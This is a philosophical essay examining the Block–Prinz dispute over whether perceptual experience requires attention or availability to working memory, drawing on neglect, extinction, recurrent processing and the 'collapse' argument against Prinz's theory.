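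Block also welcomed Tyler Burge's argument against treating any potential for access as part of experience. The experience of seeing something red happens at a particular time, and it is hard to see why a report that the person *would* make later, if asked, should be part of what that experience is. Block had not tried to rule out potential access directly, and he adopted Burge's argument against philosophers who compare consciousness with a disposition such as solubility. He names Prinz among those who make potential access a condition of experience.

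Burge's argument has considerable force against a theory on which being conscious just is being accessible, but less against what Prinz wrote in 2007. Prinz says that the neural correlate of consciousness is the *process that underwrites* accessibility, and that process is taking place while the person sees red. Similarly, a sugar cube has the molecular structure that makes it soluble even if it never touches water. Prinz did not yet know what the process was. In his commentary he suggests a distinctive pattern of neural activity, or perhaps activity above some critical level. Three years later, De Brigard and Prinz offered synchronised firing as their best guess.

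## From 2007: whether subjects' reports show that experience needs accessibility

Prinz and Block agree that people can experience a letter that they never manage to name. They disagree about things that working memory could not have encoded at the time because people were attending elsewhere or brain damage prevented them from attending. Prinz holds that people do not experience such things, and his main evidence is that people say they don't. But to report something, people have to attend to it and hold it in working memory, and Prinz and Block disagree about whether experience requires those same abilities.

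Block calls this the methodological puzzle of consciousness research. A scientist who wants to know what experience is in the brain starts with clear cases, in which people confidently report an experience, and looks for the brain activity these cases share. But the machinery of reporting is also active in every clear case. Unreportable experiences are impossible if that machinery is part of experience and possible if it isn't, and no report can show which is right. Chemists don't have this problem with water, because nobody thinks that our access to water molecules is part of what they are. They can therefore draw conclusions about water too far away for any signal from it to reach us.

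Neither side thinks that experience requires speech or gesture. Some people lose all language after brain damage and yet plainly see things and feel pain. Block also mentions a woman who met the criteria for a vegetative state. When Adrian Owen and his colleagues asked her to imagine playing tennis, her premotor cortex became active, as it does in healthy people, and stayed active for 30 seconds, until they asked her to stop. She could not speak or move on request, but she could follow an instruction and keep it in mind. Her case is evidence that experience doesn't require outward report, but not that it can occur without working memory.

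### Inattentional blindness, neglect and patient G.K.

In experiments on inattentional blindness, people comparing two lines miss a word or shape in plain view, but they do see words and objects that attract attention, such as their own names or a smiley face. De Brigard and Prinz infer from the misses that people need attention to experience something, and from the exceptions that attention is enough. The second inference is weaker, because the brain had to recognise the name before attention turned to it, and the experiment does not show whether that early stage was conscious.

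Neglect seems to support Prinz too, because patients who have lost some of their ability to attend to one side of space also deny seeing things there. In *Is there Consciousness Outside Attention?*, undated slides commenting on Prinz, the philosopher David Chalmers thinks it is unclear that these patients experience nothing on the neglected side, and he suggests that they may have lost more than attention. If the damage makes information from that side generally inaccessible, neglect could show that experience needs accessibility without showing that it needs attention.

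The extinction patient G.K. can identify a single object on either side, but when there is one on each side he reports only the one on the right. Geraint Rees and his colleagues scanned him while he looked at faces, and found that his fusiform face area, a region on the underside of the temporal lobe, responded nearly normally to a face he denied seeing. This needs explaining because activity in that area follows the experience of faces closely. In binocular rivalry, for example, one eye receives a picture of a face and the other a picture of a house, and the person sees the face for a few seconds, then the house, then the face again. Activity in the area rises and falls with what the person sees, although the pictures don't change.

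Block lists several explanations for why G.K. would deny seeing the face. G.K. may have experienced the face without knowing it. The face area may be only part of what makes an experience one of a face and not of a house, and the rest may have been missing. Or G.K. may have lacked something that every experience needs, whatever it is an experience of. Prinz's theory implies that G.K. lacked attention on his left, so the representation of the face never became available to working memory and he never experienced the face. In 2007 Block leaves open whether G.K. experienced it and concludes only that brain activity of this kind can be strong without the boost that attention provides.

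Even that smaller conclusion is a problem for Prinz's suggestion that the process behind accessibility might just be neural activity above a critical level. G.K.'s activity was nearly normal for the faces he denied seeing, so the critical level would have to lie in the narrow gap between that activity and his activity for the faces he reported. Prinz's other suggestion, a distinctive pattern of activity, fits the case better, because two responses of similar strength can differ in pattern.

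Extinction patients pose another problem for Prinz. Block cites work showing that they can often say whether the thing on the left matches the thing on the right while denying that they see anything on the left. He takes this as evidence that a person can see something, though perhaps unconsciously, without attending to it. Prinz can agree, but comparing two objects seems to require working memory. He would have to say either that the information about the left-hand object reached the patient's judgement by some other route, or that only the result of the comparison entered working memory.

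If G.K. did experience the face, Block has to explain how the experience was G.K.'s. In his commentary on Block's paper, the philosopher Joseph Levine says that an experience to which the person has no access at all hardly seems like consciousness, because there must be something it is like *for* someone. He distinguishes this sort of access from access by the systems that produce reports. Block accepts the distinction and, changing his mind since 1995, grants that people are in some way aware of all their experiences. He thinks this awareness may be as trivial as the sense in which everyone who smiles smiles their own smile. Alternatively, an experience may consist partly in an awareness of itself. Either way, he says, G.K.'s experience of the face would be his own, because it would belong to the same visual field as whatever he sees on the right. Kevin O'Regan and Erik Myin object in their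 commentary that this leaves Block with "a poor-man's cognitive access". Block's concession narrows the disagreement, since he now accepts, as Prinz does, that experience involves some relation to the person who has it. Prinz takes that relation to be availability to working memory, which Block rejects without settling on an account of his own.

### Prinz's dilemma and Block's replies

In his commentary, Prinz turns the dispute about subjects' denials into a dilemma for Block. Block does not think that activity in the earliest stages of vision is conscious, partly because these stages keep responding, during binocular rivalry, to the picture that the person does not see. But the evidence that the person doesn't see it is their own report. If Block treats such reports as authoritative, he must also believe people who say they saw nothing in inattention experiments, and give up the claim that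 experience can be inaccessible. If he doesn't, he cannot rule out experience in the primary visual cortex, in the relay station between eye and cortex, or in the retina.

Prinz anticipates that Block could avoid relying on other people's reports by taking part in a rivalry experiment himself and confirming that he sees one picture at a time. Prinz replies that Block should then accept the same kind of evidence from inattention experiments, since anyone who tries them can notice how they differ from Sperling's.

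Block (2008), in *Overflow, access, and attention*, his response to the 32 commentators, rejects both trusting reports absolutely and not trusting them at all. He says research on consciousness has to start with reports, but a scientist can overrule one if the best explanation of all the evidence requires it. Chemists who define an acid as a proton donor can still use other kinds of evidence to find acids. He compares the problem with measuring the diameter of the moon, where different techniques give different results. Astronomers can find out how large the errors are only by making more measurements, which they use to test models of the sources of error. Similarly, he thinks, we could use a good enough theory to identify which reports to reject, and that theory would not attribute experience to the retina.

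He offers Anton's syndrome as an example of reports that are certainly wrong. These patients are blind but believe and say that they can see. The example doesn't count against Prinz, who vouched for reports only "under non-pathological conditions" and allowed that some patients' reports are unreliable. But the same restriction weakens Prinz's own use of neglect and extinction. G.K. has brain damage that affects his awareness of one side of space, so Prinz has given no reason to trust his denials.

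Block also gives an example from healthy people. Experimenters flash a word, such as "reason", very briefly and then ask the subject to complete "rea__" with any ending that does not make that word. Subjects often write "son", more often than they would if no word had appeared, as though they had not seen "reason". But they avoid the flashed word more successfully when errors carry a penalty. Block infers that they saw the word, or parts of it, with too little confidence to say so. The result suggests that healthy people can deny or fail to report what they see. It does not support the existence of inaccessible experience, though, because subjects who can use the information when they have a reason to evidently had access to it.

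Block therefore needs a reason to trust reports in rivalry but not after inattention. Chalmers supplies one. He gives most weight to reports of current experience and least to later denials of experience, because an unattended experience may well leave no memory. In rivalry, people can look for the face while its picture is in front of one eye and report at that moment that they see only a house. That is good evidence against experience in the retina, which is still responding to the face. In an inattention experiment, people answer a question about a past moment when they were busy with something else. They cannot check by looking again, because they would then be attending to the stimulus.

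Stazicker (2018), in *Partial report is the wrong paradigm*, argues from the principle that data support a hypothesis only if they make it more probable. People can report only information to which they have cognitive access, so someone without access will fail to report it whether or not they experienced it. Failures to report are therefore equally consistent with the view that experience requires access and with its denial. Stazicker directs this argument mainly at Block's use of the overflow experiments, and he groups Prinz's theory with those on which experience requires access. But the argument applies equally to Prinz's use of inattentional blindness. Stazicker recommends looking for something that perceptual consciousness does in cases where everyone agrees that it is present, and then asking which processes are best suited to doing it.

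### Feedback in the visual brain

Lamme's theory gives Block a criterion for consciousness that does not depend directly on reports. During roughly the first 100 milliseconds, signals sweep forward from the visual areas towards the front of the brain. This sweep picks out separate features, and nearly everyone agrees that it is unconscious. Then recurrent processing begins, with feedback that at first stays among the visual areas. If attention selects the information, it spreads to areas that control action, so the person can report it. Everyone agrees that people are conscious of information that has spread this far. Researchers disagree about whether people are conscious of it when the feedback stays among the visual areas.

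Lamme argues in his commentary that recurrent processing should be classed as conscious because it binds features into objects and separates them from their background, which is how conscious perception presents the world. Anaesthesia suppresses recurrent processing but not the forward sweep. Lamme adds that masked stimuli, which people do not see, can still activate neurons at the front of the brain, so activity there cannot be what makes a perception conscious.

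Some of the best evidence for recurrent processing comes from magnetic stimulation, in which a pulse applied to the scalp disturbs the cortex beneath it. Stimulating V5, an area that responds to motion, can make people see moving flashes of light. Alvaro Pascual-Leone and Vincent Walsh followed a pulse to V5 with one to V1, the primary visual cortex, about 50 milliseconds later. People then mostly saw stationary flashes, as expected if the experience of motion requires a signal to return to V1. In a later study, Juha Silvanto and colleagues showed people moving dots and found when a pulse to V5 disrupted their perception of the movement. A pulse to V1 also disrupted it 50 milliseconds earlier, when it would have interfered with the signal going to V5, and 50 milliseconds later, when it would have interfered with the signal coming back.

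Hakwan Lau and Navindra Persaud reply that Block cannot use this evidence consistently. The subjects in these experiments say that they no longer see motion. If people can have experiences that they cannot report, the pulse may have blocked only their access to the experience, and the feedback may be part of access. Block again appeals to inference to the best explanation. This is fair in principle, but it means that recurrent processing is not a test of experience independent of reports, because the evidence linking it to experience comes from cases in which scientists believed what subjects said.

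In his "mesh" argument, Block explains overflow by placing the basis of experience at the back of the brain and the controls of working memory at the front. As evidence, he notes that in monkeys, neurons at the front keep firing while the animal waits to respond, and damage to them impairs delayed responses but not immediate ones. In humans, lobotomies and other frontal damage do not seem to make the world look dimmer or less colourful.

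The argument is much stronger against Dehaene than against Prinz, whose theory requires only that a conscious state be able to send signals to the front of the brain. A letter that someone attends to but never encodes could produce activity only at the back of the brain, as Block suggests. Block tries to extend his conclusion to theories like Prinz's in a single sentence. If actual workspace activity is not part of experience, he writes, "it is hard to see how anyone could argue" that potential workspace activity is. But Prinz can reply, as he can to Burge, that the process that lets signals travel forward is under way before any of them arrives. Schlicht (2012), in *Phenomenal consciousness, attention and accessibility*, also rejects Block's case for separate neural bases and interprets the evidence without separating experience from accessibility.

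So Block and Prinz can agree about feedback that accompanies attention, but they disagree about feedback that occurs without attention. Block says that if the activity in G.K.'s face area turns out to be recurrent, there will be evidence of an experience that G.K. cannot know about in those circumstances.

De Brigard and Prinz reply that the feedback "is just attention going back into early visual areas" to help signals travel forward into working memory. This would explain why disrupting feedback disrupts experience. They think their explanation is simpler than Lamme's, because Lamme needs one process for consciousness and another for attention. In support, they cite recordings that Marty Woldorff and colleagues made from people attending to one side of space. Attention changed the response of the visual cortex after about 80 to 130 milliseconds, and a second effect appeared at nearly the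 same place on the scalp about 140 milliseconds later, which suggests that activity related to attention had returned to the same low-level area.

These recordings show that attention can produce feedback, but not that all feedback is attention. De Brigard and Prinz admit that their account still needs testing, and say that the decisive reply to Lamme would be a case of experience without feedback. Such cases are hard to produce because the usual way to prevent feedback, following one stimulus quickly with another, also hides the first from view. They suggest studying patients without V1, some of whom have visual experiences in their blind field under certain circumstances.

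Block's response to the commentaries predates this reply, but his general position suggests an objection. Suppose G.K.'s face area shows recurrent activity when he denies seeing the face. If all recurrent activity is attention, G.K. is attending to the face, and on Prinz's theory he experiences it, which is what Block suspects. Prinz could avoid this result by saying that only some recurrent activity is attention, but he would then need a way to tell which activity counts, and he would lose the advantage in simplicity he claims over Lamme.

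### Block's direct answer on attention

In his response, Block also argues directly against Prinz's claim that experience requires attention. He relies partly on experiments in which people attend to a very demanding task at the centre of a screen while a picture appears to one side. They can still report some things about the picture, such as that it showed a face. Block concedes that it is hard to be sure the task leaves them no attention to spare, and De Brigard and Prinz later pointed out that having almost no attention is different from having none.

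Mika Koivisto and Antti Revonsuo's study of electrical activity on the scalp raises the same problem. They showed people masked letters in different positions and compared two signals, one that goes with seeing a letter and one that goes with selecting it as relevant to the task. The signal for seeing came first, and at the start did not depend on which letters people had to select. De Brigard and Prinz reply that people spread some attention over the whole display, and that selecting a letter is a further step. They say that nobody would have experienced the unselected letters if those letters had received no attention, citing inattentional blindness. Their reply loses this support if inattentional blindness doesn't show that experience is absent.

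Block's other argument is that people can see finer detail than they can attend to, even when their attention is not elsewhere. At the centre of gaze, they can see lines about a sixtieth of a degree wide separately, but they can move their attention from one line to the next only if the lines are five to ten times wider. Someone looking straight at a speckled hen may see many of its speckles individually and still be unable to single any of them out or count them. Block says that people see these speckles consciously without attending to them, and he applies the point to Prinz by name.

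Prinz can say that attention spreads over the hen's whole side and makes the speckles available together. But that may not be enough, because his theory ties each conscious representation to availability for working memory, and it is unclear how working memory could encode a particular speckle that the person cannot pick out. He does better to say that people experience a speckled surface and to deny that they experience each speckle individually.

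Block, in *Seeing and Windows of Integration*, returns to a case he had used in 2013 against theorists who tie consciousness to attention, including Prinz. Away from the centre of gaze, objects that are close together interfere with one another, an effect called crowding. In "identity-crowding", the objects are identical. According to Block, people looking at a row of identical letters off to one side can see a letter in the middle although they cannot attend to it separately. Richards, in *Identity-Crowding and Object-Seeing*, replies that people see only a jumbled texture, and that unconscious perception and thought explain why they can say what the letter is. Taylor and Sayim, in *Crowding, attention and consciousness*, also reject Block's interpretation and favour one that gives a larger role to inference. Correct answers do not settle whether people see the middle letter, because they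 could infer it from its neighbours. The question is whether the letter itself looks like anything to them, and the evidence for that is again their reports.

### Chalmers's alternative

Chalmers thinks the names "inattentional blindness" and "inattentional amnesia" both presuppose an answer about whether people experienced the object. The second refers to the rival view that people experience the object but fail to notice or remember it. He suggests "inattentional inattention", because the experiments show most clearly that an object in plain view can fail to attract attention. Prinz needs a further assumption to conclude that people did not experience the object. If he assumes that experience requires attention, he assumes what he is trying to prove. If he assumes that people attend to everything they experience, anyone who believes in unattended experience will disagree. He could assume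 only that people would attend to a striking or surprising experience, but Chalmers replies that these experiments may show this to be false.

Prinz also has evidence besides subjects' denials. Two shapes flashed one after the other in different places normally look like a single moving shape, but unattended shapes do not produce this effect. Prinz concludes that people do not experience the unattended shapes. Chalmers answers that the brain must bind the two flashes together for them to look like motion, and that lack of attention often prevents binding. He gives a similar answer about differences in guessing and later behaviour, which he says show that attention was missing but would occur even if the person had experienced the shapes.

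In Chalmers's alternative framework, consciousness requires accessibility, whereas attention requires access. Being conscious of something allows a person to attend to it, so attention works like a searchlight moving within a field of consciousness. This framework would classify the cases differently from Prinz's theory. The person comparing two lines could easily have attended to the shape beside them, so the shape was accessible and the person may have experienced it. G.K. apparently could not attend to the face on his left while something on his right competed with it. If that made the face inaccessible, he did not experience it.

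Chalmers thinks that the experiments are broadly compatible with both views, and he does not claim that they favour his own. He thinks the choice may depend on which view better explains what consciousness does for thought, knowledge and meaning. But he claims that his framework fits better with how consciousness ordinarily seems to us, since it allows a continuous visual field in which people attend to one thing after another.

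If Chalmers is right, Prinz keeps the claim he made against Block in 2007, that people experience only what is accessible. He loses the claim that people experience only what they attend to, and the support he draws from inattentional blindness. Prinz might drop the word "attention", as he has said anyone may, and say that an intermediate-level state is conscious when and only when working memory could encode it. But "could" would then have to cover unattended states, which the person would have to attend to before encoding them. This is close to the broad sense of "accessible" that Block rejected because it also includes unconscious states. Chalmers can avoid that objection because he says only that consciousness requires accessibility. Prinz cannot avoid it so easily, because he also holds that accessibility is enough to make a state of the right kind conscious.

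Prinz and Chalmers also disagree about the order of explanation. Prinz holds that a person is conscious of a rose because attention has made a representation of it available to working memory, while Chalmers holds that she can attend to the rose because she is already conscious of it. If Chalmers is right, a theory like Prinz's might correctly pick out the conscious states, but it would describe something that consciousness makes possible rather than what consciousness consists in.

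## 2009 to 2012: attention as a brain mechanism, and the argument that the theory collapses

Chalmers can separate consciousness from attention because he treats attention as something a person does with what she already experiences. Prinz defines attention as the process that makes perceptual information available to working memory, so he cannot separate the two. In their review, De Brigard and Prinz defend this definition as a discovery about the mind and brain. If attention turns out to be a particular process in sensory cortex, Prinz may be able to say that experience is that process and that access is only its result. But if attention is simply whatever makes information available, his theory looks like a theory of what Block calls access.

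### Attention as a natural kind

De Brigard and Prinz reject two common ways of defining attention. One is to ask what people ordinarily mean by the word. In 2008 Christopher Mole informally asked 16 women to choose the most natural of four descriptions of a sleeping mother who wakes more readily to her baby's cry than to other noises. Most chose the one on which the mother is conscious of the cry but not paying attention to it. De Brigard and Prinz then asked some friends who were not philosophers about the same case, using descriptions that contrasted consciousness with perception. Most said that the mother could hear the cry but was not conscious of it. Neither survey was rigorous, but the different answers suggest that ordinary usage is too unsettled to give scientists a definition of attention.

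The other way is to stipulate what "attention" means. In 1886 the philosopher F. H. Bradley used the word to mean a state that dominates consciousness, which makes consciousness necessary for attention. In 1998 Arien Mack and Irvin Rock, who studied inattentional blindness, used it to mean the process that brings a stimulus to consciousness, which makes attention necessary for consciousness. Each claim follows from the definition, so no experiment could have shown it to be false.

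De Brigard and Prinz propose instead to treat "attention" as the name of a natural kind, a category such as water or gold whose nature people have to discover. People used the word "water" long before chemists found out that water was H₂O. Similarly, a scientist can start with the tasks people perform when asked to attend, and then look for what these tasks have in common. The tasks include searching for an object, tracking it as it moves, monitoring a whole scene, and staying vigilant for something that may not happen. Sometimes an object also pops out without any effort. De Brigard and Prinz allow that attention may have no single nature, but they think that in many of these cases, and perhaps all, attending is a means of making perceptual information available to working memory.

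This discovery is weaker than it may seem. Subjects in attention experiments usually have to remember an instruction and then respond, and both require working memory. Nearly all such tasks would therefore involve availability to working memory even if attention were something else, such as the selection or amplification of signals, and availability were only its usual effect. De Brigard and Prinz also cite a 1985 study in which Jeffrey Moran and Robert Desimone recorded from single cells in monkeys and found that attention filtered out irrelevant information in visual areas beyond V1. Moran and Desimone suggested that this filtering might help an animal hold relevant information in memory, but they recorded only the filtering, which selection would explain just as well.

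De Brigard and Prinz also describe the common feature in two ways that are easy to confuse. One is a job, making information available. The other is "a shared underlying mechanism of availability", which different control processes can guide. Clocks share a job, although one may contain a pendulum and another a quartz crystal, whereas samples of water share a nature. If attention is a natural kind in the way that water is, it should be a mechanism. Yet later in the review they describe attentional modulation by its job, as "the process, whatever it may be," that lets information travel from sensory cortex into working memory.

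That phrase could be read in two ways. On the role reading, anything that did the job would count as attention. On the mechanism reading, the phrase points to a mechanism that nobody has fully identified, as someone might once have used "whatever fills the rivers" to point to H₂O. Attention is then the particular process that does the job in human brains, and its own nature makes it attention. In ordinary cases the two readings give the same results, since the mechanism is there and doing its job.

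### From inhibitory cells to working memory

De Brigard and Prinz's "current best guess" about the mechanism is synchronised firing. Suppose you are looking for a red pen on a cluttered desk. Pyramidal cells in your visual cortex encode what you see, including the pen's colour and shape. Interneurons located among these cells inhibit their firing. Your idea of what the pen looks like helps determine which interneurons become most active. When something pops out, such as a red dot among blue ones, competition within the visual system does this instead.

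The active interneurons inhibit the pyramidal cells that encode the pen. Because the inhibition holds these cells back at the same moments, they also tend to fire together. Signals that arrive together affect the receiving cells more than the same number spread out over time. The synchronised cells can therefore send signals about the pen forward to areas at the sides of the frontal lobes, which De Brigard and Prinz associate with short-term storage. Most activity about the rest of the desk stays at the back of the brain.

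De Brigard and Prinz cite a different study for each step in this sequence, and two of those studies used recordings from macaques. Each step has some support, but the evidence for the whole sequence in humans is indirect.

In his 2012 book, Prinz made the guess part of his theory, proposing that conscious perceptions consist of "vectorwaves" in the gamma range, a fast rhythm of roughly 30 to 100 cycles a second. The pattern of firing across a group of cells represents a feature, such as the pen's colour, while the gamma rhythm coordinates that group with others. Prinz compares this to playing different tunes on two radios while turning both volumes up and down together. The tunes remain distinct, but the listener also hears them as parts of one pattern. According to the publisher's description of the book, attention, and hence consciousness, arises when populations of neurons fire in synchrony.

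Gamma activity has not matched experience as closely as this proposal requires. Jaan Aru and colleagues reported in 2012 that gamma responses in the visual cortex did not reliably follow what people said they saw. Gamma activity also increases in high-level areas that represent categories, whose contents Prinz thinks are never conscious, but he can reply that consciousness also requires an intermediate-level representation. Aru's result is a more serious problem because it concerns the visual areas where Prinz locates experience. If it holds up, he would have to look for a different mechanism, though he could still maintain that there is one.

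The proposed mechanism also explains the difference between availability and encoding in physical terms. Synchrony lets signals travel forward, but it does not ensure that working memory stores what they carry. A person can therefore see a dot without noticing that it is red, though some things, such as a red dot among blue ones, are hard not to notice. Once working memory has encoded the dot, areas that control attention can send signals back to the visual cortex, which increase the contrast both in the neural response and in how the dot looks. So encoding can alter an experience, though on this account the experience can occur without it.

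De Brigard and Prinz are unclear about how far a signal must travel before its content counts as available. They write of activity "potentially" moving forward and of cells that are "able" to send signals, which suggests that nothing has to leave the visual cortex. But they also say that attention allows representations to "broadcast" to working memory centres, which suggests that signals must arrive there, even if nothing stores them. The second reading brings Prinz much closer to the global workspace theory.

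De Brigard and Prinz's discussion of change blindness shows how hard it can be to separate experience from storage. In change blindness experiments, people often miss a large change between two versions of a picture. This seems to be a failure of memory, since noticing a change requires retaining some detail of the earlier picture and comparing it with the later one. De Brigard and Prinz argue instead that people notice a change because they consciously experience the transformation, and that they experience it only if they are attending to the right place when it happens. They cite a study by Ronald Rensink, Kevin O'Regan and James Clark that used a flicker to draw people's eyes away from the changing feature. People missed changes even when each picture stayed up for a relatively long time, but a verbal hint beforehand removed or greatly reduced the effect.

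The study supports the claim that attention matters. But a person can experience one thing turning into another only if some trace of the earlier state remains. If working memory holds that trace, the experience of change requires encoding, and a strict access theorist is right about such experiences. Prinz could say that some other store holds it, such as the fragile visual memory that Sligte's group described.

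De Brigard and Prinz leave open whether attention causes consciousness or constitutes it, in the strong sense that the two have the same neural correlate. They say that their evidence cannot decide between these options, which is right, since both predict that attention and consciousness will always occur together. Yet they claim the advantage over Lamme of needing only one process, since they see "attention and consciousness as a single process". They can claim this advantage only if attention constitutes consciousness, so they do not stay neutral throughout.

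### The collapse argument

By 2012 Prinz had given up this neutrality and written that consciousness is attention. His critics can combine that statement with his definition of attention to argue that his theory collapses into a theory of access. The first steps of this argument are in *Consciousness, Attention, and Working Memory*, and the rest follow from what working memory does.

1. An intermediate-level perceptual state is conscious when, and only when, the person attends to it.
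2. To attend to a state is to make its content available to working memory.
3. Working memory makes its contents available for reasoning, report and the control of action.
4. So an intermediate-level perceptual state is conscious when, and only when, its content is available for reasoning, report and the control of action.

The condition at the end of step 4 is nearly Block's 1995 definition of access consciousness. If Prinz's theory is an account of what consciousness consists in, then it makes experience a kind of access and leaves no room for the distinction Block wanted to draw between the two.

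Step 4 depends on counting a content as available if it is available to a store that is itself available. Suppose a library lends books from its shelves and can fetch others from a warehouse by the next day. Whether a book in the warehouse counts as available depends on how long the reader can wait. Block said that how ready a content has to be for use is partly a matter of choice, so he has no principled reason to exclude contents that are available only indirectly. But he also excluded information that a blindsight patient can get at only by guessing, so he didn't think every route to a content was good enough.

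The argument also does not show that experience is access in general, because Prinz does not think that people experience abstract concepts, although they can reason with them and talk about them. On his theory, experience could at most be access to perceptual contents of a certain kind. Mole states the stronger version of this idea when he says that consciousness might be "one particular sort of availability to working memory".

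A more important gap in the argument is that its four steps concern which states are conscious, not what consciousness consists in. They would all be true if attention caused experience and also, separately, made information available. To show that experience is nothing more than availability, the critic has to treat the first two steps as identities. Prinz accepts one of these identities when he says that consciousness is attention. Whether he is committed to the other, that attention is availability, depends on whether attention, on his theory, is the job of making information available or the mechanism that does it.

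Prinz might not mind part of the conclusion. In his book he says that access to information seems conscious when and only when it comes with phenomenal experience, which suggests that he does not recognise access consciousness as a second kind of consciousness. But this doesn't answer the collapse argument, because someone can agree that experience is the only kind of consciousness and still ask whether Prinz has explained it as access.

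Other philosophers have already used Prinz's account of attention in this way. Myers, who argues against Block's claim that experience overflows access, treats attention as the most important access mechanism in vision, and cites De Brigard and Prinz among those who have linked it to global broadcasting and availability. Myers's term suggests that attention is distinct from access, because an access mechanism produces access.

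### Three ways out

Prinz's oldest reply is that accessible states need not be accessed, as with the letters that Sperling's subjects attended to but never encoded. This reply succeeds against the claim that his theory makes experience depend on actual storage or report. It does much less against the collapse argument, whose premises concern only availability. Block's original definition of access also required only that a content be poised for use. So if Prinz offers only this reply, he avoids the strict access theory but accepts the broad one.

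Chalmers shows that this need not be a problem. In his own framework, consciousness requires accessibility, but he doesn't conclude that consciousness is just accessibility. Prinz can take the same position, provided he can say what else consciousness is.

On the mechanism reading, attention is synchronised firing of a certain kind (or whatever scientists discover the process to be), and this process makes information available. Scientists can use availability to find the process without defining attention as availability, just as chemists can use thirst-quenching to find samples of water and still say that water is H₂O. Prinz also says in his book that the purpose of consciousness is to supply information to people who are deciding how to act, which fits this reading well. Something can fail to serve its purpose and remain what it is, as a heart does when a surgeon has clamped the aorta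 and it can't pump blood.

This is the most effective of the three replies because it blocks step 2 of the argument if that step identifies attention with a job. But it conflicts with Prinz's 2007 claim that people never experience anything inaccessible. If experience is a mechanism that normally causes access, it could occur when something prevents that access.

The remaining reply is that the term "working memory" does not cover all access. Prinz insists in his book that it "names a specific psychological system, whose properties and neural correlates have been extensively studied". Information may influence a person's choices or guesses by another route, even through another short-term store, without being available to working memory in his sense. He therefore does not have to count all usable information as conscious, which helps him if some information guides behaviour without awareness.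 Whether psychologists have found one such system is an empirical question on which he can be challenged.

This reply narrows the kind of access involved but keeps access in the theory. The system Prinz has in mind is the one people use to reason, report and plan, so step 3 remains true of it. Similarly, defining citizenship as having a passport from one particular office still defines it by passports. Prinz also needs the appeal to a mechanism if he wants to say that experience is more than a relation to that system.

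### Cutting the path to working memory

The two readings of attention have different implications when the sensory mechanism runs normally but its results cannot reach working memory. In a hypothetical case, a woman looks at a screen on which a red dot appears among blue ones. The dot pops out, so competition within the visual system drives the interneurons, and her frontal lobes do not have to direct her attention to it. The pyramidal cells that encode the dot fire in synchrony, as they would in anyone else. But every route from these cells to working memory is blocked, so she cannot say that she sees the dot, think about it or decide to press a button because of it.

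If attention is defined by its function of making information available, she is not attending to the dot, because her visual cortex is not making anything available. In that case she does not experience the dot, and Prinz's theory is a broad access theory. If attention is instead the brain mechanism, it is operating normally, so she experiences the dot without having access to it, and Block is right that this is possible.

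A third possibility is that consciousness requires both the mechanism and its function. On this view, she would not experience the dot, because the firing no longer makes it available. A creature whose brain made information available by a quite different process would not be conscious either. The table shows what each account implies.

| Case | Attention is the job | Attention is the mechanism | Consciousness requires both |
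|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronised firing makes the dot available | conscious | conscious | conscious |
| The same firing, but with the path to working memory cut | not conscious | conscious | not conscious |
| A different process makes the dot available | conscious | not conscious | not conscious |
| Can experience occur without access? | no | yes | no |

Prinz's book supports more than one column. Mole quotes the "fully unpacked" statement of the theory, on which consciousness arises when and only when the relevant vectorwaves fire in the gamma range "and thereby become available" to working memory. The word "thereby" suggests that firing automatically makes the vectorwaves available. Taken literally, though, the statement implies that the woman is unconscious of the dot, because her vectorwaves fire but do not become available.

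A second passage supports the same answer. Prinz writes that the link between gamma vectorwaves and attended intermediate-level representations is not necessary, though it is reliable enough to support claims about what would happen in other circumstances. If attention simply were the gamma mechanism, the link could hardly be contingent. So he seems to be using "attended" to mean a role that the vectorwaves happen to play. He also says that these neurons "play psychological roles that are essential for consciousness". If those roles are essential and the cut prevents the neurons from playing them, consciousness should disappear.

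Other remarks point towards the mechanism. Prinz speaks of "neural essences" and discusses, with some hedging, the conscious properties that a given vectorwave would have in every possible world where it occurs. If a vectorwave has the same conscious properties in all those worlds, cutting a fibre further along should not change them.

Prinz declines to choose when he faces the choice directly. He calls the view "neurofunctional", holds that the kind in question has both neurological and functional properties, and says that "trying to decide which is the true essence is foolish". This fits the last column of the table best. If the two kinds of property always occurred together, he might have reason to keep both in the theory, but they do not when the pathway is cut, and he has to address that case. Mole concludes that the theory explains how human brains realise consciousness, not what consciousness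 is. Even a theory with that limited aim should cover damaged human brains.

Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025) have since proposed an account with a similar structure to the combined account. They suggest that what Block called phenomenal and access consciousness are two necessary conditions for consciousness, not two types of it. On their proposal, the woman would not be conscious of the dot if her visual cortex met the phenomenal condition but the cut prevented her from meeting the access condition.

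Any account on which she is unconscious faces a difficulty related to Burge's objection to potential access. Compare her with a second woman whose visual cortex is in exactly the same state and whose path to working memory is intact, but whose working memory never takes up the dot. If availability requires only that signals could travel forward, none may have done so in the second woman. The two brains would then differ only in an unused connection, yet only the second woman would experience the dot. Many people will find it hard to believe that an unused connection could make that difference.

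Prinz can avoid this by choosing the doormat version of availability. If attended information always sends signals to working memory centres, whether or not they store it, then the cut changes what happens in the brain by stopping those signals from arriving. But he would then have to include their arrival in the basis of experience, which would no longer consist only of activity in sensory cortex. Alternatively, he can say that an intact path is a background condition, like blood flow, and not part of the experience. Michel, who reviews the dispute over the frontal lobes, describes "localists" as holding that processing in sensory areas is enough for conscious perception "given some background conditions". This would make Prinz a localist and explain why the cut ends the experience, but he would need an independent reason to count the path as a background condition.

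Brain damage sometimes approximates the imaginary case. Writers on consciousness have long cited patients who could still see after surgeons removed parts of their frontal lobes, but this evidence is weaker than it seems. Donald Hebb and Wilder Penfield's well-known patient kept his sight, but by their own account they had removed only about a third of his frontal lobes. Michel argues that the lesion evidence does not refute "prefrontalism", the view that conscious perception requires prefrontal structures. Near-complete damage to the outer surfaces of both prefrontal lobes does abolish normal conscious interaction with the world. But such a patient could not report any experience that remained, so the case does not help us choose between the mechanism and its job.

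### Carruthers and the global workspace

Peter Carruthers combines attention, working memory and global broadcast in a way that clarifies Prinz's position. In *The Global Workspace*, a post on The Brains Blog, he equates the workspace with working memory and says that phenomenal consciousness is "access-conscious nonconceptual content". Nonconceptual content is fine-grained, such as an exact shade of red rather than the category "red". Carruthers thinks concepts can be broadcast along with this content and can causally affect what an experience is like, but are not part of the experience's phenomenal character.

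Prinz's theory has almost the same components as Carruthers's. He also restricts experience to perceptual representations, holds that it requires attention, and explains attention through working memory. The two differ slightly on anatomy. Carruthers counts V1 among the mid-level areas that attention targets, whereas Prinz thinks V1 is too early in the hierarchy to support experience. When a reader asked Carruthers how his view differed from Prinz's, he called it "a hard question" that he had not thought a lot about. He then offered two obvious differences, saying that Prinz does not directly address the explanatory gap between physical facts and experience, and that he gets the distribution of phenomenal consciousness wrong. Neither difference concerns what makes a human perceptual state conscious.

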